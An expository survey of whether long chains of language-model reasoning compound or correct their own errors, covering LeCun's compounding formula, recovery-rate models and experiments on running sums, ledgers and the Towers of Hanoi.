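# Whether long chains of AI reasoning can correct their own errors

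## Reasoning chains, errors and the ways to correct them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Any step can be wrong, and later steps build on earlier ones, so one might suspect that a long enough chain will nearly always go wrong. A well-known argument expresses this suspicion as a formula. An older body of theory, however, deals with how to get reliable results from unreliable parts through checks and repetition. Which of the two better describes reasoning models depends on how often they make errors and what happens to an error after they write it down.

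### One token at a time

Language models produce text in tokens, units of about a word or less. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes this process as a loop. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and that token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next set of scores. Each prediction can draw only on the text already written.

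An autoregressive model can't delete what it has written. Once it writes that 3 + 4 = 6, the 6 is part of the input to every later token, just like the numbers in the question. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such models, because an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". This is true of the text but less clearly true of the reasoning, because the model can write another line that withdraws the wrong one, though how often this works has to be measured.

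Ordinary training doesn't help models correct their own errors. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) points out that a model predicts each step from correct earlier steps during training, but from its own earlier output during use. After an error, it has to continue from a kind of text that was less common in its training.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

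A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. The idea became popular in 2022 as a prompting method. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, reports that models of the time did badly on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, and that making the models larger did not fix this. When Wei and colleagues added worked examples with intermediate steps to the prompt, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%. The written steps act as scratch paper and also add computation before the answer, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains in a September 2026 article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

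A reasoning model has been trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without being prompted to. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For problems with a checkable answer, *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual scoring rule, which is 1 if the answer extracted from the attempt matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

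According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards only for correct final answers and for keeping to the required format, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The word "wait" also appeared in them much more often, usually before the model re-examined an earlier step.

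Training that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward a model for rechecking its work, or penalise a false step that leaves the answer correct. It encourages the model to correct errors only to the extent that doing so produces more right answers, and it rewards a lucky guess equally. One advantage over imitation is that the model trains on chains it wrote itself, including their mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly describes the company's reasoning models as learning through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

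Some of a model's computation does not appear in its written reasoning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that Astra passes some of its intermediate results through internal loops without writing them out. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses loops but doubts that they hide much, and adds that a chain of thought may not faithfully describe a model's inner workings, with or without loops. Here, "step" means a written step, because only written steps can be marked right or wrong by any reader.

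### Steps, errors and recovery

A step is one unit of reasoning that can be right or wrong given what came before it. This definition doesn't settle where one step ends and the next begins. *TRACES* (2026) found that researchers have no agreed way to divide chains. Some divide them by token, sentence or paragraph, and others ask another model to do it. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers start a new step at every blank line. The number of steps, N, therefore depends partly on how a study divides the chain. If one study's steps are twice as long as another's, the same chain has half the N and roughly double the errors per step.

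Papers also differ somewhat on what makes a step wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if one cannot justify its claims from the problem and earlier verified steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) count only false claims as errors, so a plausible claim with an incomplete justification passes. They also do not count it as an error when a chain tries an approach, finds it inadequate and drops it, unless the chain asserted something false along the way. Even with rules like these, people struggle to locate the error. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

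The per-step error rate, written ε, is the probability that a step is wrong when everything before it is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes this from the probability of failure given the text the model actually generated, which may already contain mistakes. The two can differ a lot if earlier errors make later ones more likely.

The recovery rate, r, is the probability, at each step, that a chain that has gone wrong returns to a correct state. A correct state is one from which continuing without further error would give the right answer, even if the earlier error is still in the text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses "recovery rate" to mean the share of chains with at least one detected failure that still end in a right answer. The two numbers are not interchangeable. If a chain goes wrong with forty steps left and has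 a 25% chance of returning to a correct state before the end, its r is only about 0.7%.

### Right steps, right answers and noticed errors

In a school arithmetic problem, someone has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The correct working is 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. If a model writes 3 + 4 = 6, the next lines, 16 − 6 = 10 and 10 × 2 = 20, are correct arithmetic on a wrong input, and the answer is wrong. Only the first line counts as an error for the purposes of ε. After reaching 10, the model might instead write that 3 + 4 is actually 7 and redo the subtraction.

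Models sometimes carry an error through to a wrong answer and sometimes recover from it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and found that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, carried them forward without comment to a wrong answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) planted the error 3 + 4 = 6 in a chain from a DeepSeek-R1 model. The chain carried the error forward to a conclusion of $20 without flagging it, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

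Saying that a model "got it right" can therefore mean that every step is correct, that the final answer is correct, or that the model noticed an error, in the sense that it wrote something to flag the error or changed course because of it. None of these guarantees the others, except that a chain that finishes the problem with every step correct ends in the right answer.

Yeadon and colleagues give the clearest count of how often AI models reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. They collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer but at least one false step, and 83 had a wrong answer. So 65% of the solutions reached the right answer, but only 55% did so without an error.

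The nature of the 24 errors is more reassuring than their number. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were later corrected, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the conclusion. In only two did the model reach the right answer without a valid argument. Such answers are more common on problems selected to produce them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) picked 32 questions on which a baseline model's right answers had all rested on invalid reasoning. On these, GPT-5 had 4 such answers out of 29 and o4-mini had 12 out of 25.

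Noticing an error and correcting it also do not always go together. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, the R1 models gave right answers after an uncorrected chain in 55% to 78% of the school problems with planted errors, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Without planted errors, at most 1.9% of runs had a wrong chain followed by a right answer. The pattern differs in agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with plainer models from the same families on tasks with planted faults. The reasoning models noticed the fault less often, by 9 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10 points, and recovered no better. In one environment of *SecondChance* (2026), a test of error recovery, 40 of the 84 runs that went on to complete their task left the original error in place.

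### Four means of correction

Checking a step means running it through a verifier before later steps build on it. A verifier accepts or rejects a step or an answer, and it can be the same model, another model, a program or a proof checker. It can fail by accepting a wrong step or rejecting a right one. A verifier that accepts everything never rejects a right step, but it also catches no mistakes. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic solvers as verifiers, and when they reject a step, the model goes back and tries another.

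Backtracking, or returning to an earlier point in the reasoning and continuing differently, is one way to correct an error. In Raschka's example, a model looks for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, returns to the choice and takes 3 and 7. The model can do this in writing, which leaves the failed attempt in its context. Alternatively, an outside program can record earlier states and restart the model from one of them, which removes the failed attempt from the input. Tree of thoughts, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, uses an outside program that has the model propose several next steps and rate them, then abandons the poor ones.

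Spontaneous repair happens inside a single chain, without an outside program or a request to look again. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) divides it into an ordinary solution step, an error-detection step that marks the previous step as wrong, and a fixed step that replaces the wrong one. Its forms include written backtracking and correcting a figure in place. Much of what looks like repair isn't, so counting the word "wait" would overstate how much gets fixed. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts "Wait, that's wrong" as backtracking, but not a bare "however". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and credits a recheck only if it exposed and replaced a real error. A recheck that concludes "I still get 70" doesn't count, whether or not 70 is right.

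Majority voting samples several attempts at the same problem and keeps the most common result, without changing any individual chain. When applied to final answers, this is called self-consistency. It works if correct attempts converge while wrong ones scatter. Correct attempts can be expected to converge because, as van Duijn and colleagues argue, a complex problem usually has several routes to its correct answer. Voting raised R1-Zero's score on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. But it doesn't check the reasoning, so if most attempts share a mistake, voting will select it.

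### Correction with and without outside information

Most of these methods can run on the model alone or with information from outside it, and this difference may matter more than the choice of method. Running a step through a Python interpreter brings in new facts, while asking the model whether its own step is right does not. Van Duijn and colleagues repeat the question of why a model that can improve its answer on request did not give the better answer to begin with. One plausible reply is that judging a solution is often easier than producing one, but this requires a model that judges its own work fairly. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only the checker, keeping the candidate solutions, the prompt and the decision rule fixed. A model judged its own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, enough that self-checking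 did more harm than good.

Checks that use outside information can also miss errors. An interpreter will reject 3 + 4 = 6, but it will accept 16 − 6 = 10 if that is the only step it is given, and it cannot determine from the arithmetic whether the eggs for baking should be subtracted at all. A proof checker covers every step of a formal proof, but somebody must first state the problem correctly in the formal language. DeepSeek used reference answers and a code compiler to score attempts during training, but a model trained this way may still have only its own text to rely on when solving a new problem.

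### The question

Let P(N) be the chance of a correct final answer on a problem that needs N steps. As N grows, P(N) might fall to zero, or to the rate of guessing on a yes-or-no question, as the compounding argument predicts. It might level off between that floor and one, which can happen if chains recover often enough to offset new errors. Or it might stay near one with a manageable amount of computation, which is possible under certain conditions according to the theory of redundancy.

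The last of these is interesting only if "affordable" is defined. A reasonable definition is that the total computation, including checks, abandoned branches and extra samples, grows not much faster than N. If the number of samples had to double with every few added steps, long chains could be corrected in principle, but the computation required would make them useless in practice. The increase in N must also come from problems that need more steps. A model that pads a short problem with rechecks also writes a longer chain, but a drop in its accuracy would be evidence about padding rather than about P(N).

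## The argument that errors must compound

The best-known form of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at New York University and Meta. LeCun (2023) argued in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, that each token a language model produces has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

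Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper on LeCun's preferred design for AI. But in that paper, LeCun (2022) bases his case that larger language models will not be enough on two other objections. Models that work on tokens handle continuous data such as video badly, and they have no internal variables for searching over possible plans. The lectures are the better source for the formula.

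### From premises to formula

In terms of steps, the argument has four premises. Each step has some probability ε of being wrong. That probability is the same at every step. Errors at different steps are independent of one another. And no error is ever undone, so a chain is right only if all its steps are right. The probability of success after N steps is then

P(N) = (1 − ε)^N.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun's rate, however, is per token. If a step takes 30 tokens, a 1% error rate per token means a 26% error rate per step.

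LeCun acknowledges that one of the premises, independence, is "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Fridman asked whether the training data, being mostly true, might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the set of possible prompts is so large that training can cover only a tiny part of it. This is a good reason to expect that ε will never be zero on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show what happens after an error, when a pull towards the truth would make a difference.

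The slide also shows a tree of all possible token sequences, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. A sequence that leaves the smaller tree can't re-enter it. This is true by definition if "correct" means that every token is acceptable. But the reader of a chain of thought mainly wants the answer at the end, so the natural meaning of "correct" is that the text ends in the right answer. The smaller tree then includes chains that contain a false line and later retract it, and a false line only moves the model to a branch from which fewer continuations succeed.

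### How far a given error rate reaches

One can also turn the formula around and ask how long a chain can be before its success rate falls to some level s. Setting (1 − ε)^H = s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

At ε = 1%, the horizon is 69 steps for a success rate of 50%, 10 steps for 90% and a single step for 99%. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so H is roughly ln(1/s)/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, which at ε = 0.5% is 138 steps for a success rate of 50%.

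Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same expression from LeCun's assumptions but draw an optimistic conclusion. A model with a step accuracy of 50% has a 50% horizon of one step. Doubling that horizon to two steps requires raising accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 71%. The next three doublings require 13, 8 and 4 points. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to stall while the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling.

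A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 forum post, drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. The commenter wrote that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet it "merely doubles" the length of text that stays coherent. Both readings are correct and differ only in how fast ε is assumed to fall. If developers can halve it every year, an exponential decline in N is a manageable problem.

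A single success at one length can't refute the formula, because the argument doesn't specify the error rate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got 77.9% on AIME with chains that had grown to thousands of tokens. That score is far too high for a 1% error rate per token, but the formula gives 77.9% for a 5,000-token chain if the model makes one fatal error per 20,000 tokens. One can instead test how the success rate changes with length.

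### Errors that can be undone

In 2023, there was a reason to accept the premise that errors are permanent. The commenter in *Contra LeCun* gave the example of a model writing chess analysis. Sooner or later it writes that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake, so the model carries on as if the capture had happened. Researchers who train robots by imitation face the same problem, because recordings of an expert who never leaves the road don't show a learner how to get back onto it. The commenter thought the solution would be a huge collection of model errors with corrections, and that such a collection was "unlikely to ever exist".

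Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has since provided something close to it. Even before that, another participant in the thread pointed out that models prompted to reason in writing sometimes reach a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error rises and then falls, which cannot happen if errors are permanent. The first commenter then argued instead that long generated texts become exponentially unlikely as samples of human writing. That may be true, but a proof can be valid even if it is very unlike anything a person would write.

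A few examples of recovery are enough to show that errors aren't always permanent. To find out how much difference recovery makes, one needs a model that includes it. The simplest has two states, right and wrong, and a chain moves between them at the error rate ε and the recovery rate r. If p is the probability of being right after some step, the probability after the next one is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + r(1 − p).

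The first term covers chains that were right and stayed right, and the second covers chains that were wrong and recovered. In the long run p stops changing. Setting p′ = p and solving gives

p = r / (ε + r).

If a correct chain has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step (ε) and a wrong chain has a 10% chance of recovering (r), the long-run chance of being right is 91%. If r is also 1%, it is 50%. For a chain that starts out correct, the probability of being right after N steps is the long-run value plus a remainder that is multiplied by (1 − ε − r) at each step. If r is zero, this probability reduces to LeCun's formula, (1 − ε)^N.

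| Recovery rate r (with ε = 1%) | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Recovery changes the long-run success rate, whereas a lower error rate alone only delays the decline. Without recovery, the chance of success approaches zero for any error rate ε above zero, whether ε is 1% or one in a million. With recovery, chains keep going wrong and recovering, and the success rate settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate r to ε. When ε is 1%, even a recovery rate of 0.1%, which makes hardly any difference over 100 steps, makes success more than 2,000 times as likely over 1,000 steps.

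High reliability is still hard to reach this way. A long-run success rate of 99% requires r to be 99 times ε. With an error rate of 1%, the model would have to undo almost every error at the next step, while with an error rate of 0.1%, a recovery rate of about 10% would be enough. Reducing errors therefore lowers the recovery rate needed for a given level of success. The two-state model leads most naturally to the middle outcome, in which success levels off below one.

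The model also leaves out that an error may become harder to undo the longer it stands, because later steps build on it and a correction has to revise them all. Suppose the chance of recovery is 10% at the first step after an error and halves at each later step. Then 81% of errors are never undone, and the chance of success again falls toward zero as the chain gets longer, only slightly more slowly than with no recovery.

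The limit therefore depends on whether some errors are permanent. Suppose that 1% of errors are, and that chains have a 10% chance per step of recovering from the rest. With ε = 1%, success still falls to zero eventually, but it takes about 6,600 steps to drop below 50%, instead of 69 with no recovery. For problems that need far fewer steps than that, the eventual decline might not matter in practice.

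### Are only a few tokens decisive?

Another way out of the formula is to deny that every token counts equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a small number k of "key" tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, and a remainder that grammar and the nearby text largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

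where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They argue that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, so that nearly everything depends on k. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n, which is much slower than exponentially. If k grows like the square root of n, the decline lies in between. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions, success levels off.

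Arbuzov and colleagues argue that key tokens are rare, citing other researchers' measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of success still declines exponentially, about eleven times more slowly than if every token had the error rate of a key one. In a text of 10,000 tokens, with an error rate of 1% on key tokens and none on the others, the chance of success is 37% if k is the square root of n (100 key tokens) and about 0.01% if k is 9% of n (900 key tokens). The slow growth of k is a hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

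It is also unclear what the 9% refers to. In the egg problem from the previous section, the 7 in "3 + 4 = 7" depends on the few characters just before it, so a test for dependence on distant context might well class it as unimportant, even though the whole answer depends on it.

Their distinction does help with the question of units. Much of a chain of thought is connecting prose in which a slip does no harm, so an error rate averaged over all tokens is a poor measure of the rate of errors that matter. Counting steps instead excludes most of this prose. But once N is the number of steps that a problem requires, longer problems have more decisive steps by definition, and k grows with N. The reply therefore makes the decline per token more gradual but leaves the argument about steps mostly unchanged.

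### The snowball account

Some researchers think LeCun's formula is too optimistic. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) argue in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* that the chance of an error rises as the chain gets longer. They treat each written step as an imperfect record of a hidden "implicit thought". The information lost at a step is how uncertain someone who has read the text would still be about the thought. These losses accumulate over the chain.

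To get from lost information to errors, they use Fano's inequality, a standard result which says that if a lot of uncertainty remains, anyone guessing must be wrong a certain share of the time. For the thought at step l, it gives

P(error at step l) ≥ (average loss over earlier steps − a small term) / log(number of possible thoughts − 1).

The bound depends on the average amount of information lost per step. If every step loses the same amount, the total loss grows with the length of the chain, but the average and the bound stay flat. The bound rises only if later steps lose more than earlier ones. Gan and colleagues assume this in their proof by supposing that the text contains less and less information about the thought as the chain goes on. "Error" here means a failure to work out the thought from the text. A false step such as "3 + 4 = 6" need not be an error in this sense, because its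 meaning is clear.

Their experiment tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the school math problems in GSM8K. Longer responses shared less information per token, on average, with the reference answer, and they also scored lower on quality. This fits the snowball account, but the same pattern would appear if harder questions led to longer responses. The average per token also falls with length even when the total information stays the same.

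For the rest of the analysis they suppose, partly for convenience, that the chance of getting step l right is λ × exp(−l), capped at one, where λ is a constant. The chance that the whole chain succeeds then falls faster than exponentially. If λ is exp(10), the first ten steps never fail, the eleventh succeeds 37% of the time and the thirteenth 5%. A chain of 13 steps succeeds about once in 400 attempts. For a model to get through 2,000 steps, λ would have to be around exp(2000), and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps on a simple running-sum task set by Sinha and colleagues. One can always choose λ to fit such a result, but then the explanation comes from the choice of constant rather than from the assumed decay.

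If the snowball account were right, correction would be possible but impractical. The number of samples needed to keep a fixed chance that at least one is correct at step l would grow in proportion to exp(l), so each step would need nearly three times as many samples as the one before. LeCun makes a looser objection of this kind in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. He grants that language models can reason in a simple way, by generating many candidates and selecting the best, but calls this "incredibly wasteful". He would rather have a system adjust an abstract plan of its answer before putting anything into words.

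*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also derives an exponential decline, in this case in a model's ability to distinguish a correct line of reasoning from an incorrect one. It assumes that the model's internal state has limited precision and that every update adds some uncertainty. The decline applies to a single unbroken run, and dividing the run into segments with a reset between them limits it. The theorem therefore supports organising long computations differently, which is a much weaker conclusion than LeCun's.

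### Constant, independent, permanent

Miranda accepts the algebra and proposes testing the assumptions. This would involve pairing a model with a strict verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, recording how its success varies with length, and checking whether (1 − ε)^N or the two-state chain fits the results better. If the two-state chain fits better, the formula is still valid mathematics but describes a system that nobody needs to run. This seems the right approach, but problems differ in difficulty, and as length increases, more of the successes come from easy ones. The average curve then flattens even if no chain ever recovers, so its shape can't settle the question alone and each premise needs its own test.

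The value of ε may rise or fall over a chain, contrary to the claim that it is constant. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* sketches how it might rise. If every earlier error adds a little to the chance of the next, the failure rate at step t is the initial rate times (1 + c)^(t − 1), where c is the strength of the effect. With an initial rate of 1% and c = 0.01, the failure rate reaches 2.7% by step 100. Both values are illustrative, since the paper fits neither to data. If ε instead falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite, the chance of success levels off above zero even if no errors are corrected.

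Independence matters less within a chain than LeCun's wording suggests. ε is the probability of an error at a step when all earlier steps are correct, so multiplying (1 − ε) over the steps gives the chance of a flawless chain whether or not errors are independent. But using the average error rate from a set of transcripts as ε can underestimate that chance if errors cluster. Suppose that 100 chains of 100 steps contain 100 errors, an average rate of 1%. If the errors are scattered at random, about 37 chains have none. If ten chains contain ten errors each, the other 90 have none. Some clustering is likely, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that errors were 2.87 times as frequent immediately after an error as after a correct step. Dependence between errors in separate attempts at the same problem, by contrast, makes repeated attempts less useful.

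The argument depends most on the premise that errors are permanent, which is also the hardest premise to test on short problems. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model that recovers at 0.1% per step and a model that never recovers differ in accuracy by less than three percentage points after 100 steps. Researchers therefore have to follow chains long after they go wrong, to find out which errors are never corrected and how often the others are.

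## Does the error rate stay constant as a chain grows?

The compounding formula uses the same error rate at step 1,000 as at step 1. Testing whether the rate stays constant requires a task whose steps are equally hard, since otherwise a rising error rate might only mean that the harder steps came last. Researchers have built several such tasks since 2025. The error rate often changes as the chain grows, and how it changes depends on the kind of model and what the model has already written.

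### A running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs and the list of words serves as the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan. In the first experiment, each turn had one word, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

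All the models except two with 4 billion parameters got the first turn right almost every time. But the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. By the horizon formula, a constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the first premise is false for these models, because their error rate rose instead of staying constant.

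A model might become less accurate over a long chain because of the length alone or because it is reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

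Larger models handle longer chains better but are no less prone to self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and another model with over 200 billion parameters, all answering without reasoning, stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when the record contained no errors, but they got worse as the experimenters put more errors into it. This may be because larger models are better at continuing a text in the way it began, which makes them more likely to follow a list of wrong totals with another wrong total.

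Reasoning models did much better. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get things right rather than to continue the text plausibly. But they note that the record leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. If that is why self-conditioning disappeared, the models were ignoring the bad text. A model can't so easily ignore an error in a chain it is still writing, and this experiment doesn't test that case.

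Removing earlier errors from the context also helps models that don't reason. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but a proof or a large program usually depends on more than its most recent steps.

Telling the models to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary was less successful. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their steps, became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks filled their context sooner, and they then failed more abruptly. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

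Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since an agent may repeat a failed action only because it has found no alternative.

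### Copied answers and slipping counters

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested whether a model can solve a problem when the conversation already contains a wrong answer to it, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. When the same mistake appeared five times instead of once, performance fell by a further 14% or more.

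The tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning. In the running-total task, each turn has a new answer, so copying an old one doesn't help. Nam and colleagues asked the same question again, so the model could copy an earlier answer. They also found that reinforcement learning with errors planted in the context reduced this weakness, improving performance under bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

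An average error rate can also combine abilities whose error rates change differently as a chain grows. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write a running count and either copy a code and add two numbers or report that the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 lines, the count was never wrong. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but the error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

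Part of that rise comes from the task's design, because a code can't reappear after 300 records until at least 300 records have gone by. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at those distances. But its false alarms rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second, possibly because there were more old codes to confuse with new ones. Late steps can therefore be harder than early ones even in a task built from identical steps.

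The model's count also went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, and it rarely recovered. In a separate experiment, Serval changed one line of the model's output so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and was still off by 10 up to 20 steps later. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the count within two steps.

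Every line after Serval's change was the previous count plus one, so the model made no new errors by the definition of ε, but every count was still wrong. The error rate matters much less here than the recovery rate, which was zero until the correct number came from outside. Writing the number down also seems to help. Serval contrasts this result with work by Pai and Xian (2026), in which a model made 196 dependent tool calls and lost track of a round number that it never wrote out.

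### Two thousand steps in one turn

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle no more than six words. With it, the longest list was over 100 words for DeepSeek-R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

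GPT-5's 80% success rate over 2,176 steps corresponds to about one fatal error in 10,000 steps, if the rate is constant. The test scores only the final sum, so GPT-5 may have made more errors and corrected some of them. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about one fatal error in 2,000 steps.

Adding a long list of numbers is an easy kind of long task, however, because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can in principle add many numbers at once instead of one after another. So Sinha and colleagues also had models multiply chains of two-by-two matrices, which computer scientists generally believe can't be shortened in the same way. The results were similar, with models failing to multiply even two matrices without reasoning but getting much further with it.

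### Collapse or accumulated noise?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long problems. One of its puzzles was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

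Sinha and colleagues object that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. On this reading, the models had the correct plan but made a mistake in carrying it out.

The shape of the collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. At a constant error rate of 0.1% per move, with no correction, a model would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, performance would appear to drop suddenly even though the error rate per move stayed the same.

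Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, repeated the puzzle but removed almost all the reasoning. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution and gave the models an explicit rule for which disk to move each time. They also shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed at long lengths. Accuracy can therefore collapse without any failure to find a plan, although the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested may have had that problem too.

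Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant error rate per token fitted their results poorly, and proposed a different mechanism. At each step, a model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small disturbances add up over the text and shift the model's internal output. The model writes a wrong token only if the total shift crosses a threshold. The accuracy on a task of length c is then

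accuracy = P(χ²_q < q / (ηc²)).

Here η is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The term χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. If q = 2, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−1/(ηc²)).

Suppose accuracy is 50% at length 100. With q = 2, the noise model predicts 94% at length 50 and 16% at length 200, while a constant error rate predicts 71% and 25%. Under the noise model, accuracy thus stays near-perfect for longer and then falls more steeply. At very long lengths, however, the noise model predicts the higher accuracy, with 0.7% at length 1,000 compared with 0.1% for the constant rate.

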